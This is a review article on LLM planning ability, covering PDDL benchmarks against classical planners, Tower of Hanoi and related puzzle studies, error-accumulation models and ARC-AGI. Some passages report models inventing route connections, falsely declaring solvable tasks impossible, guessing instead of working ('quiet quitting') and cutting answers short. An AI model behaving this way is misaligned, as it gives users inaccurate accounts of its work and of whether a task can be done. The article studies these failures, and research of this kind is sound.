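Floortile results show how quickly this changed. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), which has LLMs criticise their own plans, excluded Floortile from its tests because no existing method, including its own, achieved more than trivial accuracy there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 of the 45 new Floortile tasks without any help.

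Some of the successful plans were very long, including one with 1,729 steps that GPT-5 found in Miconic, the lift domain. A model that got each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a plan of that length only 18% of the time. GPT-5's plan shows that LLMs don't inevitably lose track after a few dozen steps, though a single success doesn't prove that its accuracy per step is above 99.9%.

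### Do LLMs now plan better than planners?

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu overall, but it won by a wide margin in some domains and lost by a wide margin in others, and a different random set of tasks could reverse the ranking. Running all three planners and keeping any plan that worked would solve at least 253 tasks, more than any of the models solved.

The planners beat the LLMs most clearly in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the goal unreachable. Planners handle this by searching through alternatives. Miconic is easy in principle, because carrying passengers one at a time always works. All three planners solved all 45 Miconic tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine, probably because it made errors in tracking details in tasks with up to 470 passengers. The LLMs did best in Childsnack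 and Spanner, where plans repeat similar patterns of action.

Obfuscation did not always hide the domain. Gemini's reasoning showed that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. But it never identified the other four domains, and its total fell by seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it did not. It solved four more Transport tasks after obfuscation, which shows that results from a single attempt contain some luck.

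GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes after obfuscation and DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths, so meaningful names still help many models. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%, but its score understates the effect because the model wrote far more reasoning on obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that QwQ-32B, a smaller open model, also needed long reasoning, typically 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld task. Test-time compute can evidently make up for much of what a model loses when the names stop being helpful.

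The planners also need far less computing power. They typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. A classical planner can also guarantee that a plan it finds is valid, whereas an LLM's invalid plan looks the same as a valid one until someone checks it. VAL can check plans with little computation if a correct PDDL description exists, so Kambhampati and colleagues' argument for an external checker still holds, even though their claim that LLMs cannot plan does not.

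Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, or 32%. The best single planner failed on 35%, so these failures reflect the difficulty of the tasks as well as the model's unreliability. Each model had only one attempt per task (pass@1), so the study can't show whether Gemini would solve the tasks it failed on a second try, or solve the same 245 again.

### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch. This gives the shortest plan for the three-block puzzle above, but it can waste many moves with larger stacks.

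Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plan. They work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. They designed Blocksworld tasks whose shortest plan they could calculate directly. In most of them, each tower contains at most one block that the goal mentions, and the bottom block of the goal stack never has to move once it is uncovered. The length of the shortest plan is then

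2 × (number of blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

because each covering block needs an unstack and a put-down, and each goal block except the bottom one needs a pick-up and a stack. Bohnet and colleagues made the tasks larger and larger until the model failed:

| What grows | Tasks | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, number of towers and number of goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 |
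| Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Height of the towers, with one goal block in total | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

Only 61 of the 174 plans worked, though many of those did track the optimum with the "near-perfect precision" that the researchers attribute to the models in their abstract. The researchers deliberately pushed the tasks to extreme sizes, so these figures don't give a general failure rate. Where the failures began is more informative. When height, towers and goal blocks grew together, Gemini found the shortest plan for all of the 15 easiest tasks, which took up to 422 steps, but for only one of the 18 hardest.

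The successes also depend on each tower having only one goal block. The model can then clear the towers separately and build the goal afterward, which avoids the conflict in the Sussman anomaly. Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, which suggests that it was following a fixed procedure. With two goal blocks in each tower, the order of moves matters more. Gemini still found 18 valid plans, but only five were as short as possible, and the others were typically 25% to 35% longer than the shortest plan.

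Bohnet and colleagues also disguised the tasks as changes to a network of points and links, without mentioning blocks or towers. In this form, Gemini solved 14 of the 33 tasks in the first row of the table. The size of a task was a poor guide to success here, since Gemini failed on the easiest, which needs 22 steps, but solved the hardest, which needs 1,284.

LAMA solved only seven of those 33 tasks, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none, but both had just 60 seconds per task, so the comparison with classical planners is weaker than it looks. Corrêa and colleagues, who gave their planners 30 minutes, judged that classical planners have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

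### Giving a model an external planner

Another option is to let the LLM describe the problem and leave the planning to a classical planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system in which an LLM translates a request into PDDL, a planner solves it, and further LLM calls repair the PDDL if something goes wrong. They tested it on four sets of PlanBench tasks, with 50 problems in each set and three runs. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

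| PlanBench tasks | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing from the planner because its scores were already close to perfect. GPT-5.4 gained a great deal, but its scores without the planner are suspiciously low, because GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6% on the same four sets without the planner. Something in the set-up, such as how much reasoning GPT-5.4 did, may have lowered its scores.

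Another weakness is that La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each plan matched a reference answer, instead of running VAL on the final answers. When GPT-5-mini marked the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate without the planner varied by 6 to 10 points on these four sets. They acknowledge the problem and call for better ways of checking plans.

Adding a planner can also make results worse. The planner guarantees a valid plan only for the problem as the LLM has described it, so the plan may fail if the LLM has got the rules wrong. On Sokoban tasks with long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 78% of the time alone and 20% with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 76% to 68%.

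Near-perfect scores on PlanBench do not carry over to every kind of planning either. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning about topological space, meaning how things connect to, enclose or separate one another. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than those in the table, had the highest averages on the main set, 59.5% on reasoning tasks and 49.8% on planning tasks. On a second set of 8,780 tasks, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.8% on planning, while people scored 99.9%.

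### Goals that no plan can reach

A reliable planner should also recognise when a goal is impossible. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati changed 100 Blocksworld tasks so that no plan could work. o1-preview correctly identified 27% as unsolvable but produced a full plan for 54%. One answer wrongly stated that block A was on block C because A was on B and B was on C. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) found that four older models without reasoning training recognised impossible tasks in only 9% of attempts.

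One reason may be that planning involves at least two abilities, and scaling does not improve both equally. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed answers to 1,040 questions about planning from open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The statistical model that best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers was

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

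where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each a question demands, and σ turns each difference into a probability. The first ability covers single steps, such as whether an action is allowed now and what it would change. The second covers the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions could reach a given state.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second, which is needed to recognise an impossible goal. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. If they are 0.95 and 0.30, the chance of a correct answer is 28.5%, and raising the first to 0.99 increases it only to 29.7%. It is unclear whether this pattern holds for much larger models.

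A tool for testing plans seems to help. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025) gave o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, tools for looking at the blocks, testing a plan and carrying it out. It recognised all ten impossible tasks, though with so few tasks its true success rate could be as low as about 70%. It also occasionally called a solvable task impossible.

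### Planning with missing information

The tests of ordinary plans above all give the model the complete initial state, but real agents often have to find things out as they go. When Jobs and colleagues showed o3 only the top two blocks of each stack, it solved six of ten tasks, compared with eight of ten basic ones. It also needed an average of 3.1 planning attempts instead of 1.1. The extra attempts are the clearer sign of difficulty, since the difference in success is only two tasks and each task ran once.

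An agent can do badly even when it can freely look up the information it is missing. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared writing a complete plan in advance with acting step by step, where the agent could check the current state at any time but a single illegal action ended the task. GPT-4o, the best of the four older models, succeeded 78% of the time when planning in advance but only 40% when acting step by step, even though it could still have written a full plan first and then carried it out. Across all the agents, only 7% of actions followed a new check of the state, and most failures were illegal actions that a check would have prevented.

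*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on finding a coin in a building where the connections between rooms were unknown. Some agents planned only as far as they could see. Others guessed the unknown connections, planned all the way to the coin and revised the plan when an action failed. Both strategies found the coin about equally often, but guessing led to many more failed actions.

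Some of the bolder agents also received accurate statistics about the buildings, for example that one room lies to the west of another 83% of the time. With these hints, they needed about 40% fewer calls to the model than the cautious agents. However, they treated the probabilities almost as facts, partly because their instructions told them to fill in every missing connection. The experiment did not test inaccurate statistics.

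## Long puzzles with fixed rules

Some puzzles can be made larger without changing their rules or the method for solving them. If a model solves small versions but fails large ones, the extra length is a likely cause, and the size at which it starts to fail is a measure of its reliability. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the accuracy of reasoning models falls to almost zero once such puzzles pass a certain size. Critics replied that the test was unfair, or that the models had the right method but made errors carrying it out.

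### Four puzzles that can grow

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The usual method is to move all the disks except the largest to the second peg, move the largest to the third peg, and move the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and n disks take 2^n − 1.

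| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 | 7 to 9 disks (127 to 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forward | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
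| Blocks World | Merge two stacks of blocks into one in a set order | roughly proportional to the number of blocks | about 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Any illegal move made the answer wrong, but the solution did not have to be the shortest. They paired reasoning models with similar conventional ones: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

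On small puzzles, the conventional models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds failed almost every time, even when the researchers gave them equal token budgets and counted a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded.

The reasoning models at first wrote more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew. Close to the size where accuracy collapsed, they began to write fewer, although most were far below their token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This matters for the case for scaling because allowing a model more test-time compute does not help if the model doesn't use it.

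In another experiment, the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle, but accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The models probably knew this famous method already, so including it may have added nothing new. Even so, the result shows that having the method was not enough. A similar result for Checker Jumping is weaker evidence because the "algorithm" in that prompt was a general search that tries moves and backtracks, so the model still had to find the solution.

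### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability p and that its errors are independent. Its chance of a perfect run on n disks is then p^(2^n − 1):

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
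| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks and almost always fail with twelve, even if it reasoned the same way in both cases. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) object that the Apple team did not compare its results with such a baseline, and suggest that the collapse may be just what probability theory predicts.

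The published results do not fit the simple formula, however. An extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if errors were independent, it should roughly square the chance of success. As Marcus notes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved seven disks less than 80% of the time and could hardly solve eight. If its accuracy on seven disks was close to 80%, it should have solved eight about 64% of the time. That gap is too large to be bad luck in 25 attempts.

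The position of the first wrong move is also hard to explain with independent errors. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If errors were independent, the position of the first one should not depend on the number of disks, except that short puzzles may end before an error happens. Something about the larger puzzle made each move less reliable.

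A model is more likely to solve a long puzzle if it can detect and correct its errors. Suppose it gets 0.1% of moves wrong but corrects nine in ten of these mistakes before going on. Only 0.01% of moves then stay wrong, and its chance of solving ten-disk Hanoi rises from 36% to 90%. A reasoning model can make these corrections in its working, before it writes out the final list of moves. In the final list, an illegal move makes the solution fail, but the model can still undo a legal mistake in Hanoi by moving the disk back. In Checker Jumping, where pieces never move backward, even a legal mistake can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

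The models in the Apple study made limited use of this possibility. On medium-sized puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often tried wrong solutions before finding the right one. On the largest puzzles, it tended to settle on an early wrong solution and spend the rest of its reasoning on it.

### Was the test fair?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus largely wrote, argues that models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 available, so models were certain to fail at that size. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. The first version put the limit at far fewer disks because it assumed that a model must write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen corrected this and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before models reach the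 token limit.

Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before they could run out of tokens.

Lawsen's revised argument is that models stop early because listing every move would be tedious, not because they can't continue. In one replication, posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A simulator marks such an answer as a failure even if the model could have continued correctly. This objection is fair for correct answers that stop early, but it does not explain answers that contain wrong moves. Asking for shorter answers did not remove the problem either. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a Spanish team split the puzzle into smaller tasks for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This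 worked reasonably well for up to seven disks, but performance still collapsed at eight.

The objection to River Crossing was partly right. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original study counted every answer to these versions as a failure. The revised study leaves them out. The main finding for this puzzle still holds, because models were already failing at the version with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

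Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether the random choice of tokens caused the failures. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness. Its accuracy still collapsed, and did so at eight disks, which it had solved 18% of the time with ordinary sampling. In Blocks World, accuracy collapsed at four blocks without the randomness, instead of at 30. Some randomness evidently helps a model abandon a bad line of reasoning, so a wrong token drawn by chance is not the main cause of the failures.

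### Writing a program instead

Models do far better if they can write code instead of listing every move. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

Khan and colleagues gave models a Python interpreter and asked them to solve River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. The reasoning model o4-mini began with a faulty strategy, simulated it, found the fault, and switched to a strategy that worked. GPT-4o, a conventional LLM, also began with a faulty strategy but ran it without noticing the fault and returned an invalid solution. Without the interpreter, o4-mini failed on five pairs and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". The interpreter therefore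 helped o4-mini test its strategy as well as take over tedious work.

The Apple team replies that tools would defeat the purpose of the test. They compare it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it at once. Programs for these puzzles are also common on the web, so a model that writes one may be recalling it. Both sides have a point. Someone who needs the puzzle solved should let the model write a program. But many long tasks can't be done by a short program, and for those it matters how reliably a model can carry out the steps itself.

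Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, thinks the results confirm what he has argued since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but break down outside it. He finds it embarrassing that reasoning models fail at a puzzle Herbert Simon solved with AI in 1957, and concludes that LLMs are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms".

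He also considers the objection that many people make mistakes with eight disks too. He answers that people invented computers to do such work reliably, and that an artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. This is a reasonable standard for a product, but it doesn't test whether a model can reason, since a person who loses track at move 90 still understands the puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi is also an odd example of a problem outside the training data, because explanations of it are widely available and only the length of the answer is unusual. Chan, in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), criticises the study more broadly for passing over mundane explanations in favour of a more exciting one.

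### Knowing the plan and failing to carry it out

One such explanation is that models can plan the solution but cannot execute it reliably. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

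Researchers tested open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer even though the task required no extra knowledge, so increasing model size improved reliability on this task.

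Accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the conversation already contains its own, perhaps because it learned in pretraining to continue a text in the same manner. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

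Reasoning training removed this effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of entirely correct ones, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Asking conventional models to check themselves only partly removed the effect.

Sinha and colleagues also calculated how long a task a model can finish at a given accuracy per step. If errors are independent and the model can't correct them, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

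H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. With the same chance of success, it could complete 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and about 6,900 at 99.99%. The last improvement, of 0.09 percentage points, would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

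They then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the conventional models they tested got beyond six. The reasoning models differed enormously:

| Model | Additions in one turn | Accuracy per step this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
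| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.8% |

The last column assumes independent errors. At GPT-5's rate, a model would solve ten-disk Hanoi about 90% of the time. But the rate may not carry over from sums to Hanoi, because each Hanoi move depends on where all the earlier ones left the disks, while a sum can be split into parts and added in any order.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested execution on the Tower of Hanoi itself. They gave the models a rule that makes each move easy to find: the position of the last 1 in the move's number, written in binary and counting from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 6 is 110 in binary, so the second-smallest disk moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not work, and asked for only the first part of the ten-disk solution, varying its length. Gemini 2.5 Flash,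 Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all became less accurate as they were asked for more moves.

This resembles the Apple result, but they interpret it differently. On their account, a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens, the resulting noise builds up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token when the noise crosses a threshold. They derive a curve with two parameters: r, the level of noise, and q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the curve for a task of length c simplifies to

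accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

This curve stays flat for short tasks and then drops steeply. If accuracy is 99% at 100 steps, it is 68% at 200 and 25% at 400. If errors were independent, it would be 98% at 200 steps and 96% at 400. The steeper curve is closer to the sudden failures the Apple team saw.

The curve fitted most of the data well across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, and Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula for independent errors did not. The good fit does not prove their explanation, because a version of their formula with different assumptions about how noise builds up fitted about as well. The curve also failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the model switched methods as the numbers got longer. It fitted again when the prompt forced the model to use one method. Better evidence comes from a remedy that the theory suggested,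 which was to have Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers as polynomials, with each digit labelled by its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

Weak execution is therefore a good explanation for failures on the Tower of Hanoi, where the next move is always easy to work out, but a poor one for failures on River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of five-disk Hanoi, but on River Crossing with three pairs it went wrong by about the fourth of 11 moves, which leaves little time for errors to accumulate. River Crossing requires planning because the solver has to search for a safe combination of passengers at every crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had also seen fewer examples of this puzzle in training.

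### Simple tasks made longer

The same decline appears outside classic puzzles. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, generated problems in counting, logic, arithmetic and travel planning, with settings that make them more tedious without requiring new ideas. In one task, the model sees a logical formula and four ways of assigning true or false to its variables, and must choose the one that makes the formula true. Guessing would give 25%. The depth of a formula is the number of layers of brackets within brackets, and these are the accuracies for formulas with up to eight variables:

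| Depth | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (no thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 68% | 97% |
| 8 | 80% | 78% | 45% | 28% |
| 12 | 43% | 38% | 35% | 38% |

Reasoning training delayed the decline, as it did in the Apple study, but did not prevent it. The travel-planning task was to find a route within a budget through a network of 20 cities. When the number of cities to visit rose from five to eight, o1's score fell from 100% to 75% and DeepSeek-R1's from 55% to 5%. These scores count a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeded (pass@5), so a single attempt would have failed more often. Most settings had only 20 problems, which is too few to make small differences reliable but enough to show drops this large.

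Malek and colleagues traced the failures to several causes besides accumulated slips. Models overlooked facts in long texts, lost track when counting several words at once, and sometimes guessed instead of working through the problem. In travel planning, they tried a few routes and then declared the task impossible, or they invented connections that fit the budget.

Models can also fail when a problem becomes easier. Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and edited them so that the answer was obvious. One original has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Proving that they can never all become the same colour takes some mathematics. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

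Every model did worse on the edited puzzles. Accuracy fell from 88% to 74% for o3, from 87% to 60% for o1, and from 75% to 20% for GPT-4o. It rose when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the setting, for example from chameleons to football fans. On the 64 puzzles used for this comparison, o1 went from 50% to 59% and GPT-4o from 33% to 52%. Many wrong answers repeated the solution to the famous original, so the problem here was memorization, which better execution of long procedures would not fix.

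### Less effort on harder problems

The fall in reasoning tokens also appears in a test with one-word answers. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a grammar and a string of symbols and asks whether the grammar can generate the string. A grammar here is a list of replacement rules. For example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F become the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72, respectively. This grammar generates "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The test uses 200 random grammars, some with hundreds of rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

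Guessing would score 50% on this test. o3 scored 70%, GPT-4.1-mini 63%, o4-mini 59%, and the other five models between 48% and 54%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, so they understood the question, but all scored close to the guessing rate on the largest grammars.

Standard methods for this problem take time proportional to the number of rules multiplied by the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes about eight times the work. The models' token use instead peaked on fairly short strings, at around 10% of the limit, and then declined. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models, and found that the models applied the rules to short strings but increasingly guessed on longer ones. In one case, a model correctly rejected a string, but said this was because the string lacked a symbol that was not in the grammar.

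They call this "quiet quitting" and, because o3 and o4-mini hide their reasoning, infer it for those models from token counts alone. The inference is plausible but indirect. Since the answer is only "yes" or "no", neither output limits nor a tendency to avoid writing out long lists can explain the decline. The decline could still come from a habit learned in training rather than a limit on what the models can do, in which case different training might remove it.

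### Where the collapse occurs now

The RELIC article came out in July 2026, but its models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the Apple study's are older still. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small versions but fell abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

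These results show that the pattern persists in models newer than those of early 2025, but they are weak evidence about its cause. Utsho and colleagues define the collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and almost any declining curve has such a point. They also assume that the accuracy of a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually. But by their own formula for compounding error, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would also decline sharply on the Tower of Hanoi, from 77% success at eight disks to 2% at twelve.

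The puzzle size at which models fail has probably risen a good deal since the Apple study. Ten-disk Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, and two signs of progress are GPT-5's run of 2,176 additions and its valid 1,729-step plan for the lift problem. The familiar limit of about eight disks in Hanoi describes models from early 2025. No one seems to have published a rerun of the Apple puzzles on the leading models of late 2026, so their limit is unknown.

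## ARC-AGI: puzzles whose rule must be worked out

In ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, the solver has to work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples. This differs from the Tower of Hanoi, where the rules are given and the hard part is following them for long enough. For years, conventional LLMs solved almost none of the ARC-AGI puzzles. By December 2026, the best system had scored above 90% on the second version, and one model had scored 100% on the third, though only in a set-up that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

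### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. But a chess program's skill may come from its programmers' knowledge or from a huge number of practice games, and the program may be useless at anything else. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can bring a program to any level of skill at a task.

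Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks require. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a short dialogue on the definition, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Chollet presented his definition as useful, not as the only true one.

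If people can prepare for a test of efficient learning, the score partly measures their preparation. Chollet therefore wanted tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen, and for which nobody could generate endless practice material. He also wanted the tasks to require no schooling, so ARC-AGI uses no language and relies on ideas that psychologists think people are born with, such as that objects persist and that agents pursue goals, along with simple notions of number and shape.

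### A puzzle with a red and a blue object

Each puzzle has about three examples, each with an input grid and an output grid, and usually one more input for which the solver must produce the output. In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves toward a blue one until they touch. The table shows a simplified version with single-row grids, where R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty cell.

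| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R R . . . . B B` | `. . . . R R B B` |
| Example 2 | `. B B . . R . .` | `. B B R . . . .` |
| Test | `B B . . R R R .` | ? |

The first example fits several rules, including "move red four cells to the right". The second example excludes that rule, since red moves two cells to the left. The rule "move red until it touches blue" fits both examples and gives `B B R R R . . .` as the answer to the test.

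Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten colours. Other puzzles involve completing a symmetrical pattern, removing noise or finding the shape that appears most often. The solver has to choose the size of the answer grid and get every cell right.

The 2019 rules allowed three attempts at each test grid, and one correct attempt was enough. The score is therefore closer to pass@3 than to pass@1, and is a weak measure of consistency. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces one correct grid has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related grids.

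### From grids to games

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. Its technical report on the newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the tests changed, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives further human results on the first two versions.

| Version | Content | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 1,000 grid puzzles | At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle; two people later scored 97% and 98% |
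| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Grid puzzles with several steps, interacting rules or symbols to interpret | Over 400 untrained people took part; at least two solved each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 135 games without instructions | 486 members of the public took part; ten tried each game and at least two finished it |

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

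In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The prompt for a model begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covers only the format of its replies. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't matter.

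The score depends on the number of actions, including those the player spends exploring. For each level that the agent completes, it is

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the middle-ranked number among the people who completed that level. This is how *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent for such games, writes the formula. If people need 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first makes up one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. An agent also can't score more for a game than the weighted share of levels it has completed.

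These rules give little credit for partial success. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, with three times as many actions as people, would score 0.7%. The human score of "100%" means that at least two of ten testers finished each game, although six or more finished many of them. Because h leaves out people who gave up, a game's ten testers would average less than 100% if any of them failed.

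### o3 and the price of an answer

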